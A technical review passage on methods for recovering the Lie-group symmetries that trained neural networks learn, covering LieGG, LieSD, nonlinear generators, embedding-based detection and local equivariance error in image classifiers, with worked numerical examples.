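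Moskalev and colleagues reduce this second problem by rescaling the logits so that their squares add up to 1. They did this to put networks with large and small outputs on a common scale, but it also makes the sum depend on the differences between logits, because the sum is divided by the length of the logit vector, which depends on those differences. The rescaling doesn't help with the tie between 6 and 9, where the length is about 7.07 before and after the rotation. In general, a vector of ten logits with fixed length can change in nine independent directions, and the sum responds to only one of them.

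Summing the logits can make a network appear more invariant than it is, but not less. A transformation that leaves every logit unchanged also leaves the sum unchanged, so a real symmetry always passes the test. But a generator can also pass if it changes the logits in ways that cancel in the sum. Hu and colleagues avoid this by giving each output component its own row. For the digits, that would mean ten rows per image, and a generator would have to keep all ten logits constant. Their matrix also has columns for the action on the output, so it covers equivariance as well, which they point out LieGG cannot do.

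### A shallow and a deep perceptron

Moskalev and colleagues first compared two perceptrons on rotated MNIST. The shallow one has 2 hidden layers of 47 units and about 40,000 parameters, and the deep one has 6 hidden layers of 116 units and about 160,000 parameters. They trained both for 300 passes through the data and extracted the symmetries from the version of each network with the highest validation accuracy.

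LieGG recovered a generator close to rotation from both networks. The shallow network had the higher symmetry bias. For comparison, a random 2×2 matrix of length 1 has a bias of about 0.85. When Moskalev and colleagues exponentiated the shallow network's generator and applied the result to an image, it scaled and sheared the digit as well as rotating it.

How much such an error matters depends on its kind, which the bias does not identify. For example, the generator J + 0.1·I, where I is the identity matrix, has a bias of about 0.10 after rescaling to length 1. Since I commutes with J, the exponential is a rotation through t combined with an enlargement by e^(0.1t). The digit is 1.37 times its original size after a half turn and 1.87 times after a full turn. The ellipse generator from the earlier example, with rows (0, −1.2) and (1, 0), has almost the same bias, but a point that starts on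 the horizontal axis at distance 1 never comes closer to the centre than 0.91 and returns to its starting place after each cycle. Because only the scaling error accumulates with the angle, it is useful to report the recovered matrix alongside its bias.

The singular values fell towards zero less sharply than in the O(5) task. Moskalev and colleagues conclude that the perceptrons learned the rotation symmetry but did not become fully invariant to it. Estimating the bias precisely also required more data, at least 5% of the training samples compared with 0.25% in the O(5) task, although there were only four unknowns instead of 25. Noise in the rows is the limit here, since three independent rows would be enough to single out the rotation generator if they were exact.

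#### What the images contribute

The experiment lacks an untrained perceptron as a control, so the images alone could account for part of the result. *Generative Adversarial Symmetry Discovery* (2023) describes a method that recovers rotation groups from data without a trained classifier. One network proposes transformations, which count as symmetries if a second network cannot distinguish the transformed data from the original. Rotated MNIST has rotation symmetry in this sense before any classifier is trained.

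To see how this could affect the polarization matrix, suppose that the pixel derivatives g(x) were pure noise. At any pixel, the squared rates of change of the brightness under rotation and under uniform scaling add up to |∇b|²|x|², and so do the squared rates under the two squeezes. The rotated digits have no preferred direction, so the two squeezes have equal squared rates on average. If the average squared rates under rotation and scaling differ, one of them, or some mixture of the two, has a smaller rate than either squeeze.

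Noise would therefore tend to give a generator with little squeeze, and could even give one close to rotation if the pen strokes mostly curved around the centre. But it would not bring the smallest singular value near zero unless the strokes were almost perfect circles, so the gap between that value and the other three is better evidence of learning than the direction of the singular vector. Running the same extraction on an untrained perceptron would show how much better it is.

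#### The CIFAR-10 check

Moskalev and colleagues repeated the extraction on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a perceptron with seven layers of 400 units on randomly rotated photographs, and the symmetry bias of the recovered generator again fell to about zero. The extraction therefore works on images more complex than handwritten digits. They did not train a shallow network for comparison, so the experiment provides no evidence about the effect of depth.

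### Varying depth and parameter count

The shallow and deep perceptrons differ in both depth and parameter count, so either difference could explain the cleaner rotation. To separate the two effects, Moskalev and colleagues trained a grid of networks on rotated MNIST, with 1 to 5 hidden layers and 40,000 to 200,000 parameters in steps of 20,000. They trained each of the 45 configurations with eight random seeds, as in their other experiments, for a total of 360 networks.

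Networks with more parameters had lower symmetry variance and lower symmetry bias. In other words, they were more invariant along their best direction, and that direction was closer to true rotation.

Depth had a less uniform effect. Among networks with the same parameter count, deeper ones had lower variance if the count was large enough. The bias fluctuated beyond three hidden layers and was lowest in networks that balanced width and depth. Some of the deepest networks were therefore very invariant to a transformation that was not quite a rotation.

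#### How much the width varied

Moskalev and colleagues describe the result for depth as an advantage of deep networks over wide ones, but the networks in the grid differ much less in width than this suggests. They all have 784 inputs, p square layers of width h, and 10 outputs, so the number of weights is

784h + ph² + 10h.

Fixing the parameter count and p determines h. The table gives the approximate width for the smallest, middle and largest parameter counts.

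| Parameters | Width with p = 1 | Width with p = 3 | Width with p = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 47 | 43 | 40 |
| 120,000 | 130 | 107 | 95 |
| 200,000 | 201 | 158 | 136 |

At 40,000 parameters, the deepest network is only 15% narrower than the shallowest, and at 200,000 it is about a third narrower. The widths differ so little because the first layer connects every pixel to every unit. In the smallest shallow network, that layer holds 93% of the weights, while a 47-by-47 layer has only 2,209, so adding four such layers requires only a small reduction in width.

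At a fixed parameter count, the grid mostly compares deep networks with shallow ones of similar width. Width varies much more down the columns, where depth is constant and the parameter count rises. With p = 1, it goes from 47 to 201. At a given depth, the grid adds parameters only by adding units, so the reported effect of parameter count is also an effect of width.

In this grid, widening a network of fixed depth lowered both measures, and deepening a network while slightly narrowing it lowered the variance. The grid gives little guidance on whether to use parameters for depth or for width, because adding depth never reduced the width by much. Smaller images would test this better. With 14×14 pixels and 40,000 parameters, going from p = 1 to p = 5 would cut the width from about 122 to about 71.

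#### Flatness and training images

Symmetry variance is also low for a network that hardly responds to any change in its input. The larger and deeper networks could therefore have lower variance without having learned more about rotation, if they were less sensitive to input changes in general, perhaps because their predictions were more confident. The ratio of the smallest singular value to the largest would distinguish the two explanations, but the comparison across the grid uses only the variance.

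Shrinking all the singular values by the same factor does not change the singular vectors, so flatness does not explain the lower bias. The drop in bias with parameter count is therefore the more reliable of the two results.

Using training images could also favour the larger networks, which can fit those images more closely without being more invariant on other images. Repeating the extraction on held-out digits would show whether the networks keep the same ranking.

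#### Accuracy

Across the grid, test accuracy had a correlation of −0.49 with symmetry variance and −0.31 with symmetry bias, so more accurate networks tended to learn the rotation symmetry more exactly. A straight-line fit on symmetry variance would account for about 24% of the variation in accuracy, and a fit on symmetry bias for about 10% (the squares of the correlations). Moskalev and colleagues note that some networks learned the symmetry differently and still performed equally well.

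The reported p-values for both correlations are below 0.0001. A correlation of −0.31 across the 45 configuration averages would have a p-value of about 0.04, so the smaller values must come from treating each trained network as a separate data point. However, eight runs of the same configuration are not independent evidence about configurations.

The correlations also do not establish whether invariance improves accuracy. Extra parameters may independently raise accuracy and lower the symmetry variance, which would correlate the two even if neither affected the other. Comparing networks of the same depth and width that differ only in random seed would rule out this explanation.

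All these results come from perceptrons trained on a single symmetry, and the largest network has only five times as many parameters as the smallest. Widely used vision models are often hundreds of times larger and have very different architectures. Moskalev and colleagues call for larger studies with more advanced models.

### Other evidence on network size

No one appears to have repeated the sweep since its publication in 2022. Later experiments on network size used other measures and architectures, and their results conflict on the direction of the effect.

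Duan and Montúfar (2025), in *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks*, found that a smaller network was more invariant. They trained two-layer networks with 7 or 15 hidden units on MNIST, using data augmentation and squared error. They measured invariance using finite transformations instead of derivatives. For each test image, they averaged the output over the image's orbit and computed the mean squared relative deviation from that average. If the outputs on an orbit of four images are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.0, the result is 0.005. The median of this deviation over the test images was significantly smaller with 7 hidden units than with 15. They take this to mean that invariance is harder to learn from data when a model has more parameters.

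This does not directly contradict the LieGG sweep, because the network sizes do not overlap. Each input has 196 numbers, so the first layer has 1,372 weights in the smaller network and 2,940 in the larger, while the smallest network in the sweep has about 40,000 parameters. The smaller network also has to pass all the information about the digit through seven hidden units, fewer than the ten digit classes, and this bottleneck may matter more than the number of parameters.

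The measures also differ, because Duan and Montúfar test the transformations used in augmentation, while symmetry variance is measured along whichever direction the network is most invariant to. A network could therefore improve on symmetry variance and get worse on Duan and Montúfar's measure.

#### What theory predicts about width

Duan and Montúfar also prove two results relevant to width. The first is about linear networks, which have no activation functions and so compute a single matrix product. If such a network trains with squared error on every transformed copy of sufficiently varied data, every critical point of the loss (where the gradient is zero and gradient descent can stop) is an invariant function. This holds however narrow the narrowest layer is, so differences in invariance between linear networks of different sizes can only come from stopping training early or having too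 little data.

The second result concerns two-layer nonlinear networks in the limit of infinite width, where a fixed function called the neural tangent kernel describes training. The kernel measures how strongly a training step on one input affects the prediction for another. The initial weights are random with no preferred direction, so the kernel keeps its value when the same rotation acts on both inputs. If the training set also contains every transformed copy of every example, the effects of the copies average out over the group, and the prediction is exactly invariant, even at inputs unlike those in training.

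This gives a reason to expect wider networks to be more invariant, as they are in the LieGG grid. But the proof assumes a finite group and a training set with every transformed copy of each example, while rotated MNIST draws its angles from a continuous range and does not include each digit at every angle. The proof also covers only two-layer networks, so it does not explain the effect of depth.

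The theory and the experiment on 7 and 15 hidden units together suggest that invariance might not change steadily with width. A very narrow network may lack the capacity to keep a digit's orientation, and a very wide one may average it out, while networks of intermediate width may be less invariant. A sweep from ten hidden units to several thousand could test this, with depth and the measure of invariance held fixed.

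#### Width in a convolutional network

In *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023) trained WideResNet-40, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 at widths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 times the basic number of channels. They measured equivariance to shifts by shifting the input and correlating the resulting activations with shifted copies of the original activations.

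The wider networks had less translation equivariance in their intermediate layers but about the same invariance at the end. Bruintjes and colleagues had predicted more equivariance in the smaller networks, reasoning that a small network benefits from a more efficient representation. Convolution already builds in much of the translation symmetry, so the experiment partly measures how well training preserves it. Perceptrons have no built-in rotation symmetry and must learn it, so width could well affect them differently.

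The results therefore differ even when only the output's invariance is considered. Greater width was associated with more invariance in the LieGG sweep, less in Duan and Montúfar's small networks, and no clear change in WideResNet-40. The LieGG sweep provides far too little evidence to conclude that larger networks generally learn symmetries better.

### Pre-training the first layers

The sweep compared only final outputs. In another experiment on rotated MNIST, Moskalev and colleagues kept the architecture fixed, changed the training procedure, and ran LieGG on the activations after each layer.

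They copied the first three layers of a seven-layer perceptron with random weights, attached a classification head (a layer that converts activations into ten logits), and trained this small network by itself. Then they put the trained layers back into the seven-layer perceptron and continued training in one of two ways. Joint fine-tuning updated all the weights, while layer-wise training froze the first three layers and updated only the rest. For comparison, they also trained a seven-layer perceptron end to end.

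Symmetry variance and bias were about the same in the final layer under all three procedures, and very close in the layer before it. In the intermediate layers, these values depended on the procedure. The three-layer network learned a more accurate rotation, and was more invariant to it, than the same three layers trained as part of the full perceptron. Fine-tuning and layer-wise training also gave the full perceptron's intermediate layers lower bias and variance than ordinary training did.

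Moskalev and colleagues suggest that an architecture and a dataset together determine a preferred level of symmetry at the output, whatever the training procedure. They attribute the difference in the earlier layers to the fact that the labels define the symmetry. In ordinary training, the labels act at the network's output, far from the first three layers.

#### Distance from the labels

Experiments on convolutional networks fit this explanation. *Revisiting Data Augmentation for Rotational Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) retrained separate layers of a network on rotated images and found that every layer could gain some invariance, but the layers nearest the end gained much more. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (2022) found that training ordinary convolutional networks on rotated images made their outputs and late representations more invariant but did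 not make their earlier layers more equivariant.

Bruintjes and colleagues trained seven-layer convolutional networks on upright digits and on digits in four orientations. The networks' rotation equivariance differed visibly only in the late layers. If invariance does form mainly near the labels, pre-training a three-layer network puts the third layer closer to the labels, and invariance forms there earlier than it otherwise would.

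Joint fine-tuning trains the first three layers twice, so any differences from the same layers in the ordinary network may be due to extra training. Training the ordinary network for the same total time would control for this. Layer-wise training freezes the first three layers, so they must give the same values as in the small network, and only the later layers provide new evidence.

The measurement is also harder to interpret in hidden layers. Applied to a hidden layer, the published code would sum all of the layer's units, which leaves more room for cancellation than summing ten logits. The scale of the activations can also differ between training procedures at the same layer, and this affects the variance but not the bias. The lower bias is therefore the more convincing sign that pre-training improved the intermediate layers.

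Moskalev and colleagues propose that such layers could be useful for transfer learning, where a network trained on one task is the starting point for another, but they did not try this. A direct test would reuse the first three layers on a new set of rotated images with few labels, and compare the resulting accuracy with the accuracy achieved using layers from an ordinarily trained network.

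## Other ways to compute the generators of a trained model

LieGG searches for matrices that transform the input without changing the output. It therefore doesn't cover networks whose output should change with the input, or transformations that no matrix can express. Several other methods that start from a trained model cover one or both of these cases. Most of them also solve a linear system built from the network's derivatives, but for different unknowns.

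### The Lie derivative as a linear operator

The framework of Otto and colleagues, whose journal version appeared in November 2025, begins with a group G of candidate transformations, such as all rotations and shifts of space. Each candidate generator ξ has two parts. One is a velocity v_ξ(x), with which the input x starts to move, and the other is a matrix B_ξ, which gives the matching change in the output. The Lie derivative of a network F along ξ is

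(L_ξF)(x) = ∇F(x) v_ξ(x) − B_ξ F(x),

where ∇F(x) is now a matrix with one row per output. The first term is the rate at which the output really changes, and the second is the rate at which an equivariant output would change. For an invariant function B_ξ is zero, and if v_ξ(x) = Ax, the formula reduces to LieGG's ∇F(x)·Ax.

The Lie derivative L_ξF is linear in ξ, so the generators along which it vanishes form the nullspace of the linear map that sends ξ to L_ξF. Otto and colleagues prove that if F is continuously differentiable, this nullspace is the Lie algebra of F's symmetry group within G. Each subalgebra of G's Lie algebra belongs to exactly one connected subgroup of G, so the nullspace determines the whole connected part of the symmetry group.

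To compute the generators, one can choose a basis ξ₁, …, ξ_q of candidates and form the q×q matrix S whose entry Sᵢⱼ is the average over the inputs of (L_ξᵢF)(x)·(L_ξⱼF)(x). Eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero give the coefficients of the symmetry generators in this basis. For any other eigenvector of length 1, the eigenvalue is the mean squared Lie derivative along the corresponding combination of candidates.

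The diagonal entries of S test each candidate separately, but a combination of candidates can generate a symmetry of the network even when no single candidate does. For the ellipse function F = x₁² + 1.2x₂², the derivative is 0.4x₁x₂ along the rotation generator J and 4.4x₁x₂ along the squeeze K, which has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). If x₁²x₂² averages 1 over the data, the rows of S for these two generators are (0.16, 1.76) and (1.76, 19.36). Both diagonal entries are nonzero, but the determinant is zero. The null direction is 11J − K, a multiple of the generator found earlier, which has rows (0, −1.2) and (1, 0).

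The choice of units affects approximate symmetries. If the candidates include both shifts and rotations, switching the unit for shifts from pixels to image widths changes the size of a unit shift relative to a rotation of one radian. This doesn't change an exact nullspace, but it may change which candidate has the smallest non-zero eigenvalue.

The number of inputs the average needs depends on the function, and for polynomials the framework gives a number that is enough. Under a linear action, the Lie derivative of a polynomial of degree d in m variables is another polynomial of degree at most d. If it vanishes at (d + m)!/(d! m!) points drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one it vanishes everywhere. Ten random points would be enough for the cubic x₁³ + x₂², where three points gave a false generator. For general smooth functions, Otto and colleagues show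 that some finite random sample almost surely suffices, but they have no rule for when to stop sampling.

Their numerical experiments test a training penalty based on this operator, not extraction from a trained network, so they don't measure how accurate extraction is.

### Solving for input and output generators together

In the framework above, the candidate group fixes how the output moves once ξ is chosen. One can instead let G consist of all pairs of invertible matrices, one acting on the input and one on the output. A candidate is then a pair (A, B), and the condition for equivariance is

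B f(x) = ∇f(x) A x.

LieSD, the method of Hu and colleagues, is based on this equation. With n inputs and m outputs, there are n² + m² unknowns, and each example contributes m equations.

A small example is the function f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁² − x₂², 2x₁x₂), which squares a complex number. It doubles the angle of a point, so turning the input by 30° turns the output by 60°. Let A have rows (a, b) and (c, d), and let B have rows (p, q) and (r, s). Three points give six equations:

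| Point | Output | Equations |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | p = 2a, r = 2c |
| (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | p = 2d, r = −2b |
| (1, 1) | (0, 2) | q = a + b − c − d, s = a + b + c + d |

The first two points give a = d and b = −c. Substituting these into the last two equations gives q = −2c and s = 2a. Two unknowns, a and c, remain free, and the solutions are

A = aI + cJ, B = 2aI + 2cJ.

With c = 1 and a = 0, the input rotates and the output rotates twice as fast. With a = 1 and c = 0, the input grows by a factor of eᵗ and the output by e²ᵗ. Comparing the coefficients of x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂² shows that these solutions hold at every point.

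A method limited to invariance would set B to zero, and the equations would then force A to be zero too. If the method instead added the two outputs together, as LieGG's code does with logits, it would wrongly identify the squeeze with rows (1, −1) and (−1, −1) as a symmetry, because its effects on the two outputs cancel in the sum.

A and B do not always have to be independent. If a network models the velocity of a system, dx/dt = F(x), its output must transform the same way as small displacements of its input, so B = A for a linear action. Hu and colleagues also used one generator for both input and output when the network predicted a system's next state from its current one.

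### Errors in three physics tasks

Published errors for LieSD cover three small perceptrons. Two are the two-body and moment-of-inertia networks from the earlier discussion of false symmetries. The third predicts whether a jet, a spray of particles produced by a collision, came from a top quark. Its inputs are the energy and momentum of 20 particles per jet, and Hu and colleagues take the correct answer to be invariant to rotations, boosts (changes to a moving frame of reference) and overall scaling.

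| Task | Unknown entries | Near-zero singular values | Mean space error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bodies | 16 | 1 | 0.027 |
| Moment of inertia | 27 | 5 | 0.00007 |
| Top quarks | 16 | 7 | 0.0015 |

The space error measures how far the span of the recovered generators is from the span of the true ones. It sums the squared distance of each true generator from the recovered space and of each recovered generator from the true space. When each space has one generator of length 1 and the angle between them is φ, the error is 2 sin²φ, so an error of 0.027 corresponds to about 6.6°. For the seven top-quark generators, an error of 0.0015 means that no principal angle between the two spaces exceeds about 1.6°. Seven is also the correct number of generators, made up of three rotations, three boosts and one scaling.

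These errors are lower because Hu and colleagues constrained the unknowns in advance. In the top-quark task, they made all 20 particles share one 4×4 generator and set B to zero. In the inertia task, letting the output generator mix all nine matrix entries freely raised the space error from 0.00007 to 34.

The two-body result varied the most. Five networks, trained for ten passes on 18,000 examples, gave errors from 0.0004 to 0.10, or angles from about 0.8° to 13°. Only the initial weights were random, so the spread comes from the networks. For Hu and colleagues, who want to know the symmetry of the task, a deviation of 13° is an error, but it may correctly describe what that network learned.

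However, the data may make these differences look larger than they are. The second body always mirrors the first, so training does little to constrain the network's gradient in directions that break this relation. The candidate generators can move the two bodies independently, so the equations include these poorly determined gradients.

### Nonlinear generators

In Otto and colleagues' formula, the velocity v_ξ(x) need not be a matrix times x. For example, the transformation x → x/(1 − tx) has velocity x² at t = 0. It sends x = 1/t to infinity, so its natural domain is the line with a point at infinity added, which forms a circle. The general form of the theory covers manifolds that are not vector spaces, such as this circle.

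The function F(x, y) = 1/x − 1/y does not change when the same transformation acts on x and y, because the transformation subtracts t from both 1/x and 1/y. Linear algebra can recover this symmetry from three candidates that together span a Lie algebra: a shift with velocity (1, 1), a scaling with velocity (x, y), and the new transformation with velocity (x², y²). At the point (1, 2), the derivatives of F along them are −0.75, −0.5 and 0, and at (1, −1) they are 0, −2 and 0. The nullspace therefore contains only multiples of the third candidate. A search over 2×2 matrices would find nothing, because F has no linear symmetry.

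If the family of transformations is unknown, one can write each component of the velocity as a linear combination of functions from a library, such as 1, x₁, x₂, x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂², and solve for the coefficients. The equations remain linear. A larger library makes a symmetry easier to find but less informative. For example, the function x₁³ + x₂² has no continuous linear symmetry, but it is constant along the velocity field (−2x₂, 3x₁²), which a quadratic library can represent. Every smooth function F of two variables is constant along (−∂F/∂x₂, ∂F/∂x₁).

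The number of generators also depends on the library. If F is constant along a velocity field, it is constant along any multiple of that field, even if the multiplier varies from point to point. For F = x₁² + x₂², a linear library gives the rotation (−x₂, x₁). A quadratic library adds x₁ and x₂ times this field, which makes three null directions, although the level curves of F are the same. Choosing the candidates from a known finite-dimensional group, as Otto and colleagues do, avoids this overcounting.

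Differential equations restrict the possible symmetries more, because a symmetry must also transform the derivatives consistently. For example, the heat equation u_t = u_xx equates the rate of change of a temperature u with its second derivative in space. Multiplying x by eˢ and t by e²ˢ multiplies both u_t and u_xx by e⁻²ˢ, so solutions remain solutions. This change in the derivatives is called the prolongation of the generator. *Explicit Discovery of Nonlinear Symmetries from Dynamic Data* (Hu, Li and Lin, 2025) proves that the prolongation is linear in the library coefficients, so a singular value decomposition can still find those coefficients.

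Their method, LieNLSD, estimates the derivatives of u from neighbouring data values and trains a network to predict, for example, u_t from u and its spatial derivatives. The network's gradients give the coefficients of the linear system. Finally, LieNLSD searches for combinations of the recovered generators with few non-zero terms, which makes the formulas easier to read. For the wave equation, Hu and colleagues note that methods restricted to linear symmetries miss the shifts and a family of nonlinear symmetries called special conformal transformations.

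The LieNLSD paper also uses the recovered symmetries to augment the training data of networks that solve differential equations, and reports that accuracy over long simulations improved by more than 20%. This is evidence that the generators describe the equations well, but weaker evidence about the network inside LieNLSD, whose fitting errors are mixed with errors in the estimated derivatives.

### Orbits in the embedding layer

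A method that predates LieGG uses the network's activations instead of its gradients. In *Detecting Symmetries with Neural Networks*, Krippendorf and Syvaeri (2020) reasoned that a classifier should place inputs from the same orbit close together in its embedding layer, the last layer before the output. One can then use the embedding to collect inputs from the same orbit and fit generators to them.

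Their simplest test used the function V = −2.3r² + r⁴, where r is the distance from the origin. They trained a perceptron with seven layers of 80 units to sort points into 11 classes, each a narrow band of values around −1, −0.8, and so on up to 1. Each class with a negative value contains two circles, with radii of about 0.76 and 1.31 at V = −1. The labels don't distinguish the two circles, but the embedding put them in separate clusters. It did not split the classes with a single circle.

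The clusters alone do not identify rotation, because a function that is constant on ellipses could also have two separate curves in one class, and a classifier could separate those just as well. The network might also keep the circles apart because they are already apart in the input, with points of other classes between them. Krippendorf and Syvaeri checked for that in a second task, with the symmetry group SU(2), and found no such clusters in the raw inputs. They also found that regression networks did not reveal symmetries in the same way.

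The generators can be estimated from pairs of neighbouring points in an orbit. The difference between two neighbours approximates a small step Tp, where T is the unknown generator and p is one of the points. Linear regression over many pairs gives an estimate of T. Repeating this in different planes gives many estimates. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which these estimates vary most, which shows how many independent generators there are.

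On noisy synthetic points, the variation dropped sharply after three components for rotations in three dimensions and after six for rotations in four, which are the correct numbers of generators. The individual generators were less accurate. In a test with two independent rotations, one recovered block had off-diagonal entries of −1.13 and 0.78, whose magnitudes would be equal for a true rotation. Distinguishing SU(2), which has three generators, from the group of all rotations in four dimensions, which has six, required two orbits moving together, because either group can move a point to anywhere on the same sphere.

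For images, they took 2,000 rotated copies of the digit 8 and reduced each image to three numbers by principal component analysis. The recovered generator was close to a rotation in two of those numbers, with main entries 1.00 and −0.99 and no other entry above 0.08 in size. But they picked out the 8s by label, not from a network's embedding, so this result describes the data rather than a trained network. Their other generator tests used synthetic points, so none of their tests computed a generator from a trained network's clusters.

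The clusters can also reveal discrete symmetries, which derivatives cannot detect. Krippendorf and Syvaeri trained a network to predict two numerical properties of Calabi–Yau manifolds, geometric spaces used in string theory. The same manifold can have many descriptions, and the training labels did not show which descriptions belonged together. Nearest neighbours in the embedding nevertheless grouped the descriptions by manifold, with accuracy above 95% for 86.6% of the manifolds.

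### Symmetries of the data and symmetries of the network

Other methods look for symmetries of a dataset or learn them while training a model. LieGAN, an adversarial method, searches for transformations that preserve the distribution of the data, and it recovers rotations from rotated MNIST without a classifier. *Deep Learning Symmetries and Their Lie Groups, Algebras, and Subalgebras* (2023) presents a method that trains a network to produce symmetry transformations of a dataset. Its loss also requires the generators to be closed under the commutator, which LieGG's singular vectors need not be. The dimension of the algebra is the largest number of generators for which the loss can reach zero.

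Some methods find or encourage symmetry during training. *Physics-Guided Deep Learning for Dynamical Systems* (2021) describes L-conv, an architecture that learns generators from the data. Augerino, which both Hu and colleagues and Otto and colleagues discuss, averages a network's output over a range of transformations and learns how wide to make the range. Otto and colleagues also propose a penalty, the sum of the singular values of the map from ξ to L_ξF, which encourages the model to break a candidate symmetry only where the data require it. All three methods change the model, so their results don't show what an ordinary network would have learned.

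The two-body task shows how the symmetries of a dataset and a network can differ. On evenly distributed data, LieGAN's mean error was 0.0003, or about 0.7°, much lower than LieSD's. Hu and colleagues then made the distribution uneven by rotating every example in which the first body was in the first or third quadrant of the plane by 90°, which left those quadrants empty. The laws of motion stayed the same, but the dataset no longer had rotation symmetry. LieGAN's error rose to 0.94, or about 43°, while LieSD's rose only to 0.07, or about 11°.

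LieSD does better here because it measures how the output responds to a small rotation of each example, which does not require the rotated example to be as common in the data as the original. The result therefore describes the network only where there were examples, in two of the four quadrants. Rotating a body by 30° can move it from the second quadrant into the third, where the network had no training data, and Hu and colleagues did not test whether the equivariance continues there.

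In the top-quark task, LieGAN needed the number of generators in advance. Given the correct number, seven, it had a space error of 2.5, compared with 0.0015 for LieSD. When it was set to find nine, its space error fell slightly, to 2.2, and its orthogonality error rose. Hu and colleagues report that LieGAN did worse with nine, but the orthogonality error adds up the overlaps between pairs of generators, and nine generators have 36 pairs while seven have 21.

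One can also estimate the symmetries of the underlying function without a network and compare them with the network's. Otto and colleagues suggest estimating the slope of the function's graph from nearby input-output pairs and using it in place of the network's gradient. This needs at least as many close neighbours around each example as the input has dimensions (784 for a handwritten digit), and more if the data are noisy, so it is practical mainly for inputs with few dimensions.

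A network may learn a symmetry of its training data only roughly. Moskalev and colleagues compared a shallow and a deep perceptron trained on the same rotated MNIST digits, and extracted a different generator from each. A method that examines only the data would return the same generator for both networks.

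## Equivariance in 410 image classifiers

The methods described so far search a trained network for unknown generators. If the transformation is already known, it is enough to measure how far the network departs from equivariance to it. This measurement takes little enough compute to be practical for large networks, and in 2022 Gruver and colleagues applied it to 410 pretrained image classifiers.

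### The Lie derivative and local equivariance error

Suppose a network f takes an image x and outputs another image, such as a mask of the object. To test it for rotation, rotate the input by a small angle t, run the network, and rotate the output back by t. If f is equivariant, the result is f(x) for every t. Otherwise the result drifts away from f(x) as t grows. The rate of drift at the start is the Lie derivative of the previous section, written in a form that suits images:

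Lf(x) = d/dt [gₜ⁻¹ · f(gₜ · x)] at t = 0,

where gₜ is the rotation through t. The output of a classifier should stay the same, so there is no need to rotate it back.

The Lie derivative has one entry per output. To get a single number, Gruver and colleagues square the entries, add them up, average over the images and divide by the number of outputs. They call the result the local equivariance error (LEE):

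LEE(f) = (average over x of ‖Lf(x)‖²) / (number of outputs).

For example, suppose a small shift raises the probability of "cat" at a rate of 0.3 per image width and lowers the probability of "dog" at the same rate. Moving a 224-pixel-wide image by one pixel then changes each probability by about 0.3/224, or 0.0013. With two classes and one image, LEE is (0.3² + (−0.3)²)/2 = 0.09.

The published code defines a function of the angle t that rotates a batch of images by t, applies the network and, if the output is an image, rotates the output back. Automatic differentiation then computes the derivative of this function at t = 0 without a finite step. The rotation uses bilinear interpolation, where each new pixel is a weighted average of the four nearest original pixels. The weights vary with t, so the derivative exists even though the pixels lie on a fixed grid.

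LEE and LieGG's symmetry variance are both values of ‖Ea‖²/N when the network has one output and the generator A has length 1. Here E is the network polarization matrix and a lists the entries of A. LEE is the value for a chosen generator, while symmetry variance is the smallest value over all such generators.

### Splitting the error between layers

The Lie derivative obeys a chain rule, which makes it possible to trace the error to individual layers. Suppose the network applies h and then f, and that the feature map between them should rotate like an image. Rotating this map back and then forward again changes nothing, so

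gₜ⁻¹ · f(h(gₜ · x)) = gₜ⁻¹ · f(gₜ · [gₜ⁻¹ · h(gₜ · x)]).

The square brackets contain the same test as before, applied to h alone. The operations outside the brackets are the test applied to f. Differentiating at t = 0 gives one term for each:

L(f∘h)(x) = (Lf)(h(x)) + Df · (Lh)(x),

where Df is the matrix of derivatives of f at h(x). The first term is the error that f introduces. The second is the error from h, after f has enlarged or reduced it. Repeating the step for a network with layers f₁, …, f_N gives

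L(network) = Σᵢ Dᵢ · Lfᵢ,

where Dᵢ is the derivative matrix of all the layers after layer i.

Gruver and colleagues take the length of each vector Dᵢ · Lfᵢ as that layer's contribution. Computing Dᵢ in full would take a lot of computation, so they instead compute the vector's dot product with random vectors z, each of which requires one ordinary backward pass. The square of z · (Dᵢ · Lfᵢ) equals, on average, the squared length of the vector. They use 100 random vectors per layer and average over 20 images.

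The layers' contributions can cancel. If one layer raises a probability at a rate of 0.3 and a later layer lowers it at the same rate, each contributes 0.3, but the network's error is zero. Imamura, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) therefore note in *Local Equivariance Error-Based Metrics for Evaluating Sampling-Frequency-Independent Property of Neural Network* that the sum of the lengths is only an upper bound on the length of the whole Lie derivative. The split also requires knowing how each feature map should transform. Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026) found in *Measuring Learned Equivariance* that a wrong assumption about this makes LEE fail on exactly equivariant steerable networks.

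### Aliasing

A row of pixels can represent only a limited range of frequencies. With 8 samples across the image, the limit is 4 cycles, half the number of samples (the Nyquist frequency). Any higher frequency produces the same sample values as some lower one. This effect, called aliasing, breaks translation equivariance.

Take a row of 16 pixels containing a wave of 6 cycles. The row can represent this wave, since its limit is 8. A layer then halves the resolution by keeping every second pixel, which leaves 8 samples and a limit of 4. The 6-cycle wave now looks like a wave of 2 cycles. The table shows what happens when the input moves one pixel to the right, which is half a sample in the output. (Pixels that leave the row at one end return at the other.)

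| Input | First four outputs |
|---|---|
| Original wave | 1, 0, −1, 0 |
| Wave shifted by one pixel, actual output | −0.71, −0.71, 0.71, 0.71 |
| Wave shifted by one pixel, equivariant output | 0.71, 0.71, −0.71, −0.71 |

Every sign is wrong because the 2-cycle wave has moved one and a half samples to the left instead of half a sample to the right. Shifting the input by two pixels causes no error, because the output moves by exactly one sample. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, halves the resolution five times, so even ignoring the borders, it is guaranteed to be equivariant only to shifts by multiples of 32 pixels.

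Gruver and colleagues prove a formula for this error. If a frequency n with amplitude Hₙ turns into the frequency Alias(n), a shift in one direction gives

‖L‖² = (2π)² Σₙ Hₙ² (Alias(n) − n)².

Frequencies below the limit stay the same and contribute nothing. In the example, 6 cycles become −2 (the minus sign means the direction is reversed), so the wave contributes (2π)² × 64 times its squared amplitude. The usual remedy is to blur the signal before downsampling, which removes the frequencies that would alias. Richard Zhang's Blur-Pool (2019) does this in convolutional networks.

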